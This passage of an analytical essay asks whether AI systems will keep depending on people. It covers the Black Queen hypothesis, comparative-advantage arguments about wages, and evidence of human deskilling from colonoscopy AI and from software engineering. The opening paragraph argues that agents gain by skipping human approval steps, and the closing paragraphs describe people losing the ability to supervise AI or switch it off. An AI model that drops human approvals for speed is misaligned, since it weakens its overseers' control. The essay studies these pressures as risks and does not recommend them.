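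Under the Black Queen hypothesis, selection can favour dependence, but only when the supply is reliable and easy to obtain. People are slow and expensive suppliers, so the hypothesis offers little reassurance that AI will keep depending on them. An agent that spends ten minutes of every hour waiting for a person's approval gets about 17% less done than a rival that never waits. The approvals are worth keeping only if they prevent errors that would lose the agent's owner more than the delay does, which becomes less likely as the agent improves. An agent is much more likely to stay dependent on a fast, cheap database.

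### Comparative advantage and its limits

The economic case for optimism is that people could remain worth employing even if AI were better at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that computing power will stay scarce, so its owners will use it where it earns the most and leave other work to people.

Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices an hour and a person can process 20. If the machine could earn $1,000 an hour doing research, each invoice it processes costs $10 in lost research earnings. A person could therefore charge up to $10 an invoice and earn up to $200 an hour, despite being five times slower.

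In the same example, if machines become so plentiful that one rents for $10 an hour, each invoice costs ten cents and the person can earn at most $2 an hour. Comparative advantage still leaves people something to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. Barnett (2025) makes this objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, arguing that if AI workers multiply faster than the factories and equipment they work with, each additional worker, human or AI, adds less output and wages fall.

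AI could also outbid people for land and energy. Smith accepts that this could happen with energy and suggests that governments could limit how much AI uses. The argument therefore depends on people having enough political power to impose such a limit, so it can't also explain why they keep that power.

A worker can also be well paid without having leverage. If the person processing invoices at $200 an hour quits, the employer can hire someone else or pay the same amount for a machine. The employer loses almost nothing, so the worker has almost no influence over anything else the employer does.

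### When people depend on AI

Emerson's account also applies to people's dependence on AI. If people lose skills because AI supplies them, they find it harder to switch AI off, and those who control the AI gain power over them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found possible signs of such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

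The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 105 per 1,000. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as in workload or the mix of patients, might explain part of the difference. It covered 19 experienced doctors for only a few months. It couldn't show whether they had lost skill or had just become less attentive when the AI was off, and a lapse in attention would be easier to reverse.

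The evidence from software is weaker still. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in 2025 and that many worried about losing deeper coding skills. The survey did not test those skills. Since then the engineers have had less practice at writing code. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

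Some people may never acquire the skills. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. In Anthropic's research teams, agents worked 19 hours for every human hour, which leaves a person about three minutes to check each hour of an agent's work. Checking that quickly takes experience, which people usually gain by doing junior work. If other companies hire the same way, fewer people will be able to supervise AI or take over from it.

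Employers could preserve skills by having people do some of the work unaided. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. It isn't clear how much practice is enough. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they still did nearly half of their examinations without it, but their doctors' unaided detection rate fell.
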